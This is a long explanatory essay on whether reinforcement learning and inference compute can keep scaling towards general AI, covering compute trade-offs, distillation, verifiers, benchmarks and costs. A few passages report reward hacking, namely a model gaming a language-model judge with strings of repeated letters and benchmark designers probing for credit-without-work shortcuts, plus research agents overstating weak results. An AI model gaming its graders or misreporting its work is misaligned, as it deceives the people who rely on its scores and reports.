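Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* cites both Jones and Epoch AI for its figure of roughly 1,000. That is more than four times the 225 that Jones found, and an increase that large would exceed the range of searches Jones tested. Using 225 instead lowers Ord's estimate of the extra RL compute needed for one GPT-sized step from a million times to about 50,000 times.

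The Epoch AI estimate comes from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which covers several techniques and gives a range for each kind of task. Ord's figure of 1,000 is the top of the range for tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or divide into easier parts.

| Source and kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
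| Jones, Hex | 15 times | 10 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, step-by-step or divisible tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, cheaply checked tasks with many attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Villalobos and Atkinson saw the largest trade-offs between training and inference compute only in programming and formal mathematics. They also extended Jones's experiment and found that the exchange rate depended on the player's strength, and that no further exchange was possible once play was perfect. For weak players, it took about 40 times the inference compute to replace 10 times the training compute. For strong players, 13 times the inference compute replaced 40 times the training compute, because larger networks alone could not reach perfect play.

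Neither study covers today's reasoning models. The Hex experiments used no pre-training, only RL by self-play, so their result compares RL with inference. Ten times the RL helped as much as 15 times the inference compute in Hex, but only as much as about three times in Ord's reading of the o1 charts. One likely reason is that RL's returns depend heavily on how much the model can learn from each attempt. In AlphaZero, the search suggests a better choice for every move, while a language model in RL may learn only whether its final answer was right.

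### A worked example with a language model

MIRI gives a rough estimate of how much extra inference makes up for less training compute in language models. To score 70% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, models in one range of training compute used about 111,300 inference tokens. Models with a tenth of the training compute used 1.6 million, or about 14 times as many. MIRI describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but a factor of 14 is only about 1.2. The models may differ in more than their training compute, so the close match with Jones's factor of 15 may be a coincidence.

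Suppose the better-trained model costs $100 million to train and one cent per answer, and the other costs $10 million to train. If tokens cost the same for both, the second model needs about 14 cents for an equally good answer. It costs $90 million less to train but 13 cents more per answer, so it is cheaper overall for up to about 700 million answers. A model trained with a tenth of the compute will often be smaller, perhaps a third of the size, which would make its tokens cheaper and raise the break-even point to roughly 2.5 billion answers.

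A company with hundreds of millions of users would pass either figure quickly, but a mathematician with one unsolved problem never would. Which kind of scaling gives the better return therefore depends on how often people will use the model. Jones was at first surprised that training and inference compute could replace each other so easily, and similarly reasoned that inference compute has to improve the result for only one case, whereas training compute has to improve it across all cases.

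### The best use of the next unit of compute

The same reasoning shows how a laboratory should divide its compute. Let *T* be the training compute, *I* the inference compute per answer and *Q* the number of answers. Let *e* be the number of orders of magnitude of inference that replace one of training. Jones's rate gives *e* = log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.18. If performance rises in proportion to

log *T* + (1/*e*) · log *I*,

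then for a fixed total of *T* + *QI* the best result comes when

*QI* = *T*/*e*.

With Jones's rate, the laboratory should spend 54% of its compute on training and 46% on inference. With Ord's reading, where *e* is 1.5, the split is 60% to 40%. At the best split, extra compute helps equally in training and inference. Otherwise, it helps more in whichever has received too little. In practice the split seems to be close to this. Ryan Kidd's *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* cites an Epoch AI analysis which found that leading laboratories will probably spend similar amounts on training and inference. The formula stops applying when either curve flattens, and it treats all problems alike.

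Snell and colleagues tested the choice directly by comparing a small model that had extra inference compute with a model about 14 times larger. If a larger model has *M* times as many parameters, the small model can use the same total compute by multiplying its inference compute by

*M* + 3 · (*D*_pretrain/*D*_inference) · (*M* − 1),

where *D*_pretrain is the number of tokens in pre-training and *D*_inference is the number the model will process in use. With *M* at 14 and equal numbers of tokens, the small model gets 53 times its usual inference compute. If it will process only a tenth as many tokens in use as in training, it gets about 400 times. If it will process ten times as many, it gets only 18 times. Extra inference generally beat the larger model when use was light, though not on the hardest questions.

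Gwern thought this comparison missed the important case because Snell and colleagues kept their models fixed and averaged over many problems, while most of the economic value lies in the hardest ones. Nobody will pay much for answers that existing models already give. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) supports the concern about difficulty with a simple mathematical model in which a reward model picks the best of several candidate answers. In this model, generating more candidates beats training on more data when the reward model is accurate and the task is easy, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

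Other results show how large the savings can be under favourable conditions. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026), from Huawei and the University of Waterloo, stops training early and makes up for it with extra inference compute. In the best case this matched the fully trained model's accuracy with 92% less training compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds a term for repeated attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

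error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *G*/*k*^γ.

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *k* the number of attempts, and the other letters are fitted constants. Since each attempt uses compute in proportion to *N*, a model a tenth of the size can make ten times as many attempts with the same compute. The best choice therefore shifts towards small models trained on far more text than the Chinchilla paper recommends. Gwern had objected to earlier arguments for such models on the grounds that a laboratory can train a large model and then distil it instead of training a small one from scratch.

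Laboratories publish little about how much additional pre-training still improves models, which limits all of these comparisons. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, judged that pre-training compute was growing more slowly than the earlier fivefold a year, though it was unclear by how much. He thought the shortage was of high-quality text, since the internet still held about 30 times as much text as OpenAI had used for GPT-4. For 2026 the best evidence is indirect. Epoch AI finds that non-reasoning models improve by 6 points a year, a little below the 8 points a year of the whole field before April 2024. Those models also benefit from distillation and other later training, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training, but it is more consistent with a slowdown than with a halt.

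### Whether inference can grow as far as training did

Pre-training compute grew about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. One participant in the *o3* thread doubted that inference compute would grow as much, because developers can't spread its cost over later uses. The participant expected people to use large amounts of it sparingly, on problems difficult enough to need it, and expected later models mostly to make better use of a given amount. This participant thought it was an exaggeration to suggest that inference scaling would simply take over where training had left off.

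Another participant replied that a better-trained model that thinks only briefly might never solve some problems, but a serious effort focused on one of them might. The first participant accepted this, and the two disagreed more about typical use than about extreme cases. On a single problem, o3 could already use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

For ordinary use, growth depends on the supply of chips and on how efficiently models use them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 must have come from something other than more compute, such as greater efficiency. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year and the number of tasks stayed the same, each task could have about 100 times as much capacity in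 three years. But demand is also growing, so new users will take up part of the increase.

More inference capacity would help only while models could use it. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* says that developers can trade training compute for inference compute over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, before returns diminish. A better-trained model can shift that range upwards. Inference compute can therefore grow a lot on a few valuable problems but much less across all uses, and in both cases how far it can grow depends on further training.

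### Turning long thinking into training data

Distillation, which Gwern saw as much of the purpose of a model like o1, spreads the cost of a model's long reasoning over all the uses of the next model. This weakens the argument about spreading costs, which depends on the reasoning being useful only to the person who asked the question.

Repeated from one model to the next, distillation forms a loop:

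1. A model works on many problems, with long chains of thought or many attempts at each, and so solves some that it would usually get wrong.
2. A verifier checks the answers, and the laboratory discards the wrong ones.
3. The laboratory removes the dead ends from the successful solutions, which leaves shorter and cleaner reasoning.
4. It trains a new model on these solutions. The new model can solve similar problems with less thinking.
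5. The new model gets harder problems and a large budget, and the process repeats.

In some cases this can pay for itself quickly. Suppose long thinking costs $10 per problem and short thinking costs 10 cents. A laboratory that spends $10 million on a million solved examples recovers the money after about a million more problems of the same kind, if the new model can solve them with short thinking. Tom Cunningham, in a LessWrong comment, stressed how often problems recur. A developer can store an exact answer, reuse an answer to a similar question, or distil the solution into the next model. The savings are small when every problem is new, though an expensive discovery may help with later problems.

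Ord describes how the loop worked in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Training began with a randomly initialised network. In each round, two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other, both using a search that ran the network thousands of times and made them stronger than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winners of the games, and began the next round with the improved network. After 36 hours the program was better than the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds by Ord's calculation.

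The final program had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. (Elo ratings predict the chance that one player beats another.) Without any search, the network was rated 3,055, about as strong as a professional. Training had distilled a great deal of search into the network's quick judgement, which made further search more productive but did not replace it. Search still added 2,130 points, which under the standard Elo formula means odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favour of the version that used it.

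DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are a more modest example from language models. Participants in the *o3* thread noted that DeepSeek used R1, its reasoning model, to help train the cheaper V3. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3's pre-trained base, so the two models improved each other. The transfer was incomplete, though, since V3 did worse than R1 on the hardest rules in Hu and colleagues' logic puzzles. The thread's second example is an attempt by the AI company Hugging Face to reproduce o1, in which a large, expensive reward model helped train a smaller main model. Both examples show that the method works for a round or so, whereas AlphaGo Zero kept improving for hundreds of rounds.

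### Where the loop can fail

The rules of Go determine who has won, but in most other work the verifier makes mistakes, and the next model is trained on them. With the verifier described earlier, which accepts 1% of wrong answers, about half of the accepted solutions are wrong when the model succeeds on 1% of its attempts, but only about 1% are wrong when it succeeds on half. So errors are most common among accepted solutions to the hardest problems, the ones the next model most needs to learn from. Training on these errors may make the model repeat them with more confidence, and a verifier built from a similar model may miss them.

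The new ability may also not carry over to other kinds of tasks. Gwern wrote that until there was evidence of "real far transfer", meaning improvement on tasks very different from those in training, o1's training method might raise benchmark scores once and then leave progress at its old pace. Ord likewise thought the loop might produce superhuman ability in mathematics and programming but not in other fields.

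The loop also works only if longer thinking keeps producing better answers than the model gives quickly. If the gains from longer search have leveled off, the long attempts add little to what the model can already do, and a new model trained on them will hardly be better. Harder problems can restart progress, but only if the model solves at least a few of them. Ord lists other possible obstacles: each round might need a larger model, take too long, or require years of engineering. As of October 2025, he knew of no public example of a laboratory making the full loop work for language models, and he thought this should give people pause. Laboratories could be running it privately, so the lack of public examples is only moderate evidence against the loop.

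Some thinking can't be compressed into a few tokens. A model could in principle learn to answer a numerical question in one token, but as Redwood Research notes, it can't write a software project in fewer tokens than the finished code contains. According to Epoch AI, heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and benchmarks tend to overstate their abilities. A model below a certain size may be unable to have strong general abilities, however good the model it was distilled from.

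### When inference counts as training

The loop makes it hard to say how much compute goes to each kind of scaling. A laboratory might, for example, use 30% of its compute for pre-training, 40% for generating attempts at problems, 5% for updating the model on the successful ones and 25% for serving customers. Generating attempts and answering customers both involve running a trained model, so inference takes 65% of the compute when counted by operation. When counted by purpose, the attempts belong to training, and inference takes only 25%. Gwern expected search to take up nearly all the work in the large data centres, because updating the model takes so little compute by comparison.

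The same ambiguity affects how gains are divided between training and inference. When a laboratory distils long reasoning into a new model, the model scores higher at a fixed token budget. A comparison like Ord's would credit that improvement to training, even though it depended on inference compute the laboratory had used earlier. Ord adds that reasoning models could write and check new pre-training material, such as proofs and computer programs, which would ease the shortage of good text. Gains from inference scaling would then look like renewed gains from pre-training.

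Ord notes that the EU's AI Act counts inference used during training towards its threshold for the most powerful models. It does not count the same calculations when the model does them for a customer.

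## Whether gains on checkable problems extend to general intelligence

Premise 4 is that the gains from RL and inference compute extend to general ability, not just to problems whose answers a machine can check. Most of the rising performance curves come from mathematics, programming and computer security, where answers are easy to check. Much professional work can't be checked this way, so a model could keep improving at checkable problems for years without becoming a good manager or scientist.

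### Why both methods depend on a check

RL training needs a verifier to identify which attempts to reinforce, and a user who generates many attempts at one problem needs one to identify which answer to keep. If the verifier can't distinguish good work from bad, RL has no useful training signal, and generating a hundred attempts gives the user no better an answer than generating one.

Tasks differ enormously in how much a check costs. This is a rough ranking, from cheapest to most expensive:

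| Task | How to check the result | Time for one check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof written in Lean | A program verifies each step | Seconds to hours | Whether the theorem is worth proving |
| A software feature | Unit tests, then a programmer's review | Minutes to hours | Untested cases, code that is hard to maintain |
| A business plan | Launch the business | Months to years | Whether the plan or luck decided the outcome |
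| A research direction | Pursue it | Years | What other directions would have produced |

The training loop that Khatri and colleagues used generated 768 solutions for each update of the model, and training takes thousands of updates. A program that checks one solution per second would get through one update's solutions in 13 minutes, while an expert who needs a day for each would need about three and a half years of work.

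Waiting for real results is even worse, because they are noisy. Suppose one business plan would succeed 60% of the time and another 50%. A company would have to try each plan nearly 400 times to tell them apart reliably.

Developers can build checks for messier work if they pay for them. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of office and professional tasks on a computer, scores the final state of the machine against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Its creators had two people complete each task independently, then looked for ways an agent could earn credit without doing the work. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route, a program that checks only the places along the way will also accept a driving route. More work therefore becomes checkable as laboratories pay for more environments like these, but each environment covers only a small part of what people do.

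One commenter on Kidd's post was optimistic because most tasks of interest are easier to verify than to solve. Another, Gwern, was more doubtful, even about mathematics, because a proof checker also accepts endless valid theorems that nobody would want.

### Using a model as the judge

One proposed way to extend RL to uncheckable work is to have a language model grade it. The grader usually gets a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer should contain. If a medical rubric gives 5 points for recognising an emergency, 3 for asking about current medicines and 2 for plain language, an answer that does only the first two earns 8 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.8.

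In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI tested whether rubrics can serve as rewards in RL where no exact check exists. They trained a model on medical and scientific questions, rewarding its answers according to a separate checklist for each question. On 1,000 questions from HealthBench, their best version scored up to 28% higher, in relative terms, than models trained with a judge that gave a single overall rating. So rubrics can work as rewards in such cases. But HealthBench also uses a model to grade answers against rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether patients would be better off.

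RL is also very effective at finding a judge's mistakes. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy described a model that appeared to reach perfect scores while training against a language-model judge. Its solutions had degenerated into a meaningless string of repeated letters, but the judge gave them full marks because its own training had included nothing similar. Developers can add each such case to the judge's training, but Karpathy expected the model to find others.

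*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides a small test of AI judges on much harder material. AI agents wrote two research papers, which AI reviewers and human experts then assessed. One AI reviewer saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. Over fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance, and the experts also rejected both papers. This reviewer raised many of the experts' main objections, such as the use of hand-picked examples, but it listed them among many minor complaints, so the agents gave them no special weight. Another reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

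If AI reviewers can recognise good research before AI agents can produce it, laboratories could use the reviewers' verdicts as a reward to improve the agents quickly. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their experiment can't establish that reviewers have this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

### Judgement that transfers from mathematics and code

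Developers might not need a judge for every field if the habits a model learns on checkable problems also help elsewhere. Planning, noticing a contradiction and abandoning a bad approach are useful to lawyers as well as mathematicians. Aidan McLaughlin, who later joined OpenAI, asked its reasoning team about this for an essay in November 2024. By his account, the team agreed that RL works best where rewards are clear and frequent, but thought that more RL would solve the problem.

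In the best-known test from 2025, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues examined more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved in other fields. They then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, some with RL and others by imitating written solutions. The copies trained with RL also did well at other kinds of task, while those trained by imitation often lost general skills.

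This result favours RL but is less encouraging for distillation, which is a form of imitation. A laboratory that distils long mathematical reasoning into its next model may have to add much other material to preserve the model's general skills. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, RL on mathematics improved performance on a planning task, which also suggests some transfer. However, both studies tested mainly on tasks with definite answers, so they show transfer from one checkable field to another and provide little evidence on whether the model would give better advice on, for example, a merger.

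Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, thinks transfer is the main weakness of current models. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, but more extreme, because laboratories train them on every competition problem they can find.

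Gwern suggested that RL systems sometimes become superhuman at a narrow set of tasks but fail when anything is slightly different, then suddenly begin to generalise when their training is varied enough. He thought something similar had happened to language models between GPT-2 and GPT-3. If RL training of language models has such a threshold, small experiments on mathematics alone would underestimate how much a model trained on thousands of different environments could transfer what it learned to other tasks.

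### Learning that lasts

Some researchers believe that language models lack certain abilities at any compute budget. The one they mention most is *continual learning*, the ability to keep improving through experience. A model's parameters stop changing when its training ends, so although it can use information in its context window, it starts the next conversation with the same parameters. Unlike an employee, who may get quicker with practice, a model that has done the same job 10,000 times is no quicker unless its developer trains it again or someone supplies notes from the earlier jobs. According to an essay on the website Normal Tech, even a far more competent successor to o3 with the same architecture couldn't acquire new skills on the job, and learning on the fly is an open research problem.

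Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, replied that a very long context window might do instead. If a worker reads, hears, says and thinks the equivalent of 40,000 tokens a day, three years of experience come to

3 × 365 × 40,000 ≈ 44 million tokens.

A model with a context window that long could keep a complete record of three years on the job and consult it before each decision, without ever needing to change its parameters.

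Several leading models offer windows of a million tokens, which hold only 25 days at this rate. In the standard design, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so filling a window 44 times as long takes about 1,900 times as many comparisons. Engineers have designs that need less computation, so a window of 44 million tokens may be achievable. It is less clear whether the model would learn from the record or only look things up in it. Reading a transcript of three years of surgery does not make someone a surgeon. A model would need practice at using such long records, and RL could provide that practice only on much shorter ones, so Nesov's reply depends on premise 2.

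Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the more basic problem is what language models learn to predict. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains that his alternative, JEPA, compresses what it observes into a more abstract description and predicts how that description will change, rather than predicting every word or pixel. A system with such a *world model* could simulate actions before taking them and so learn from fewer mistakes. One version enabled a robot to move objects it had never seen. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend this to abstract planning, but present systems can do only short, specific tasks.

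Transformer uses driving to illustrate the gap in learning speed between people and AI. Florida requires learners to log 50 hours of supervised practice, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, since a teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move, and it concerns a different kind of AI. But it explains why LeCun doubts that more computation is what AI lacks. Sutskever, whose position is milder, regards 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects the next advances to come from research, carried out on very large computers.

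Marcus makes one argument about trends and another about mechanism. In a talk reported by R&D World, he compared scaling laws to Moore's law, the trend towards denser computer chips, which held for decades and then ran out. He gave two disappointing releases of 2025, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, as examples of scaling running out. The best models have since kept improving at about the same rate on Epoch AI's index, so his argument about trends looks weaker than it did. His argument about mechanism, which doesn't depend on any release, is that neural networks often fail on problems unlike those in their training. He has held this view since 1998, and he favours systems built from specialised parts, such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures.

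In March 2026, Altman said he would bet that someone will find a new architecture that improves on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as an admission that scaling is not enough. The quoted remark doesn't go that far, because someone can expect a better architecture without thinking that transformers will fall short of AGI.

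Karpathy agrees that models lack continual learning. He also complains that RL applies one reward, based on the final answer, to every step, including the wrong turns in a solution that ended up correct. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would review the work to see which parts had helped. Still, he expects researchers to solve these problems, and in that interview he put AGI about ten years away.

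### The optimists' arguments

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2026 that the company was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. He accepts that models are *jagged*, meaning superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. As R&D World quotes him, he expects them to stay jagged but improve at their weakest tasks until AI can do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. He also expects progress in one stage of training to help the others. A better pre-trained model makes fewer mistakes when it starts RL and so learns faster, which matches what Shen and colleagues measured in small models.

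This answers Sutskever and Marcus only if models also improve where they are weakest. Brockman says they have, citing one of his engineers, who could not get a model to do low-level systems programming until a later version took a design document, built the system, measured its speed and improved it. But programming is checkable, so the example shows progress in a field that everyone agrees suits RL.

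Another argument for optimism doesn't require broad transfer. Gwern raised the possibility that people at OpenAI expected their models to get extremely good at programming and mathematics, and then planned to have AI researchers work out the rest, including continual learning. On this view, AI research is the only uncheckable field in which a model needs to do well. Gwern doubted broad transfer himself but thought complete mastery of mathematics and code would be an enormous advance.

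### ARC-AGI-3 and a model's memory of its own reasoning

In 2026, scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3, a test designed to expose a lack of generality. It consists of unfamiliar two-dimensional games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. In March, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard *harness* (the program that connects a model to the games) and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

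The percentage measures how efficiently a player completes the levels compared with people who finished them, not just the share of games solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness matters so much. The official July version deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of dropping it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

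By September, the standard harness allowed a model to carry forward notes of its choice. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. These are Astra's results with each:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
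| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. So on this test, a good memory helped more than any amount of extra thinking per move. In the adapter, more effort hardly changed the score. Maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both harnesses, probably because a model that understands the game wastes fewer moves.

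TNW also warns against the widely circulated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, which Sol used, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large gain over Sol for models released a few months apart.

These results count against the strong version of Marcus's argument about mechanism, that such models fail outside what they have trained on. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra thus learned quickly from little experience, an ability LeCun and others thought was missing. The evidence would be weaker if OpenAI had trained Astra on many similar games. Astra also retains what it learns in a game only as long as it has the record of that game, so ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within a task but not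 over a career.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By ARC Prize's measure, Astra has reached human efficiency, but only at acquiring the skills these games require. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals. The result is less directly relevant to OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work, since playing puzzle games is not work of that kind.

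### Office work with hidden information

*OSWorld 2.0* is closer to that definition. It has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim on an old company website. It must follow a tutorial, find the right amount among several receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, recover an employee number from an earlier report, ask the user about an inconsistency, and respond to a new email that arrives partway through.

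Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, completed 20.6% of the tasks at its maximum thinking level. It scored 83.5% on the older version of the benchmark, where a typical task takes a person two minutes. With partial credit, it averaged 54.8% on the new tasks, so it earned about 43% of the available points on the tasks it failed. GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13%, though it used less than a fifth as many tokens.

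The agents operated the programs and wrote code competently, but they had trouble keeping track of the whole job. They forgot constraints, missed messages, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without reviewing it. They used less than 7% of their budget to find and fix their own errors. The benchmark's creators conclude that progress depends more on better memory and self-correction than on larger budgets or bigger models.

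The lack of a verifier doesn't explain this failure, because programs check nearly 90% of the score and a model judges the rest with yes-or-no checklists. A lab could build thousands of similar tasks and use them for RL, so this weakness may be easier to fix than the lack of a good check on business strategy. The results also date from June, before Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes as the world's best model for using computers.

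A system that finished only a fifth of such tasks would fall well short of OpenAI's definition, and even further short of the Forecasting Research Institute's, since nearly every non-physical occupation involves work like this. The Metaculus question includes no comparable test, so a model could satisfy it and still fail at tasks like filing the expense claim.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

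Inference-time scaling should work best in mathematics, and by late 2026 its results there were impressive. On 6 October, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on roughly 9% of them. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, and nearly every result came from a single agent responding to a single prompt.

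The number of correct proofs is less certain. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean. Human readers have to check the rest. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some to contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of mathematics the model still can't do.

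Even a complete Lean proof does not guarantee that the written proof published with it is correct. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean version to support it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the two and found that they don't match. In one lemma, the written paper claims a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves, so the code does not guarantee the paper's argument. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, believes that the Lean code does contain a genuine solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem may well be proved, then, even though the text that mathematicians would learn from is unreliable.

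Most of the weaknesses mathematicians describe are ones Lean can't check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop", Infobae reports, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other authors better than before. OpenAI had a Lean proof of each of the ten results it announced earlier in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used recent ideas from the literature without proper credit.

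These results are roughly what we would expect if gains depend on verifiers, with proofs far ahead of exposition and scholarship. They also show that checkable problems can be hard and important, since experts had failed for decades to solve some of these. Even for the occupation of mathematician, it would remain unclear whether the model meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. The model may find proofs that 90% of professionals could not, but the job also includes choosing questions and explaining the answers. Some mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the questions itself, because they are so specialised. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this.

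### Open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues tested the shortcut that Gwern described, in which AI does the remaining AI research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to describe and control the personality traits of language models, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. For each question, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, GPUs and internet access. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results.

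The agents did all the engineering themselves. They rented and repaired GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors gave the papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' early ideas were good and close to those of the human researchers, but their judgement about what to do next was poor. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents rejected their most ambitious ideas because of small, weak experiments, then presented the negative results as findings. When AI reviewers objected, the agents qualified their claims but did not change the research.

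Both runs ended with more than half of the money for model use unspent, although the agents could see their budgets and the instructions encouraged them to use what remained. More inference compute would not have helped, because the agents did not use all they already had. On open-ended work, a larger budget can improve a result only if the model recognises that the result isn't good enough.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers, who had their own ideas about how to answer the questions, knew that AI had written the papers. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness produced similar failures, so a single model or harness is less likely to have caused them. The repeat is weaker evidence about Astra or other later models.

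An AI that failed at this kind of research could still qualify as AGI under a definition that covers only most valuable work, but not under one that covers every occupation. Whether the shortcut works depends largely on how much AI research resembles the work in these two papers. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading laboratories comes from open-ended research and how much from steadily improving well-defined measures, such as training speed, at which agents have already beaten human experts. If most of it comes from improving such measures, AI could greatly speed up its own development before it learns to choose a good research question.

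## What a hard task costs and who would pay

Premise 5 is that someone can afford the compute. People have doubted this since December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 attempted each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle 1,024 times at its high setting. The *o3* thread put the cost at $4,000 per puzzle, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) put it at about $3,000. Neither figure is a list price, because OpenAI had not yet released the model.

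At the low setting, o3 made six attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of about $20 per puzzle. The high setting scored about 12 percentage points higher. On 100 puzzles, it would solve about 12 more for an extra $300,000 to $400,000, or roughly $25,000 to $34,000 for each additional puzzle solved. Ord said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a person hired online would solve one of these puzzles for less than $5, and that o3 produced as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve one.

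In 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 98% on the same benchmark for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle. That is 6,000 to 8,000 times cheaper than o3 at its high setting, which scored lower. The comparison is rough, because o3's cost is an estimate and making 1,024 attempts per puzzle is a wasteful way to reach a high score. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the price would still have fallen several hundredfold. But developers had more than a year to prepare their models for this well-known test, so the drop is a poor guide to the price of a job that nobody has trained a model to do.

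### Three prices that move differently

People who say that AI is getting cheaper or more expensive may mean the price of a token, the price of reaching a fixed score, or the price of the best score available. These prices can move in different directions in the same year. Suppose a model scores 50% on a test by writing 10,000 tokens per question, which costs 10 cents at $10 per million tokens. A year later, tokens cost $5 per million, and a new model scores 50% with 2,000 tokens per question, for 1 cent, or 80% with 200,000 tokens, for $1. The price of a token has halved, the price of the old score has fallen tenfold, and the price of the best score has risen tenfold.

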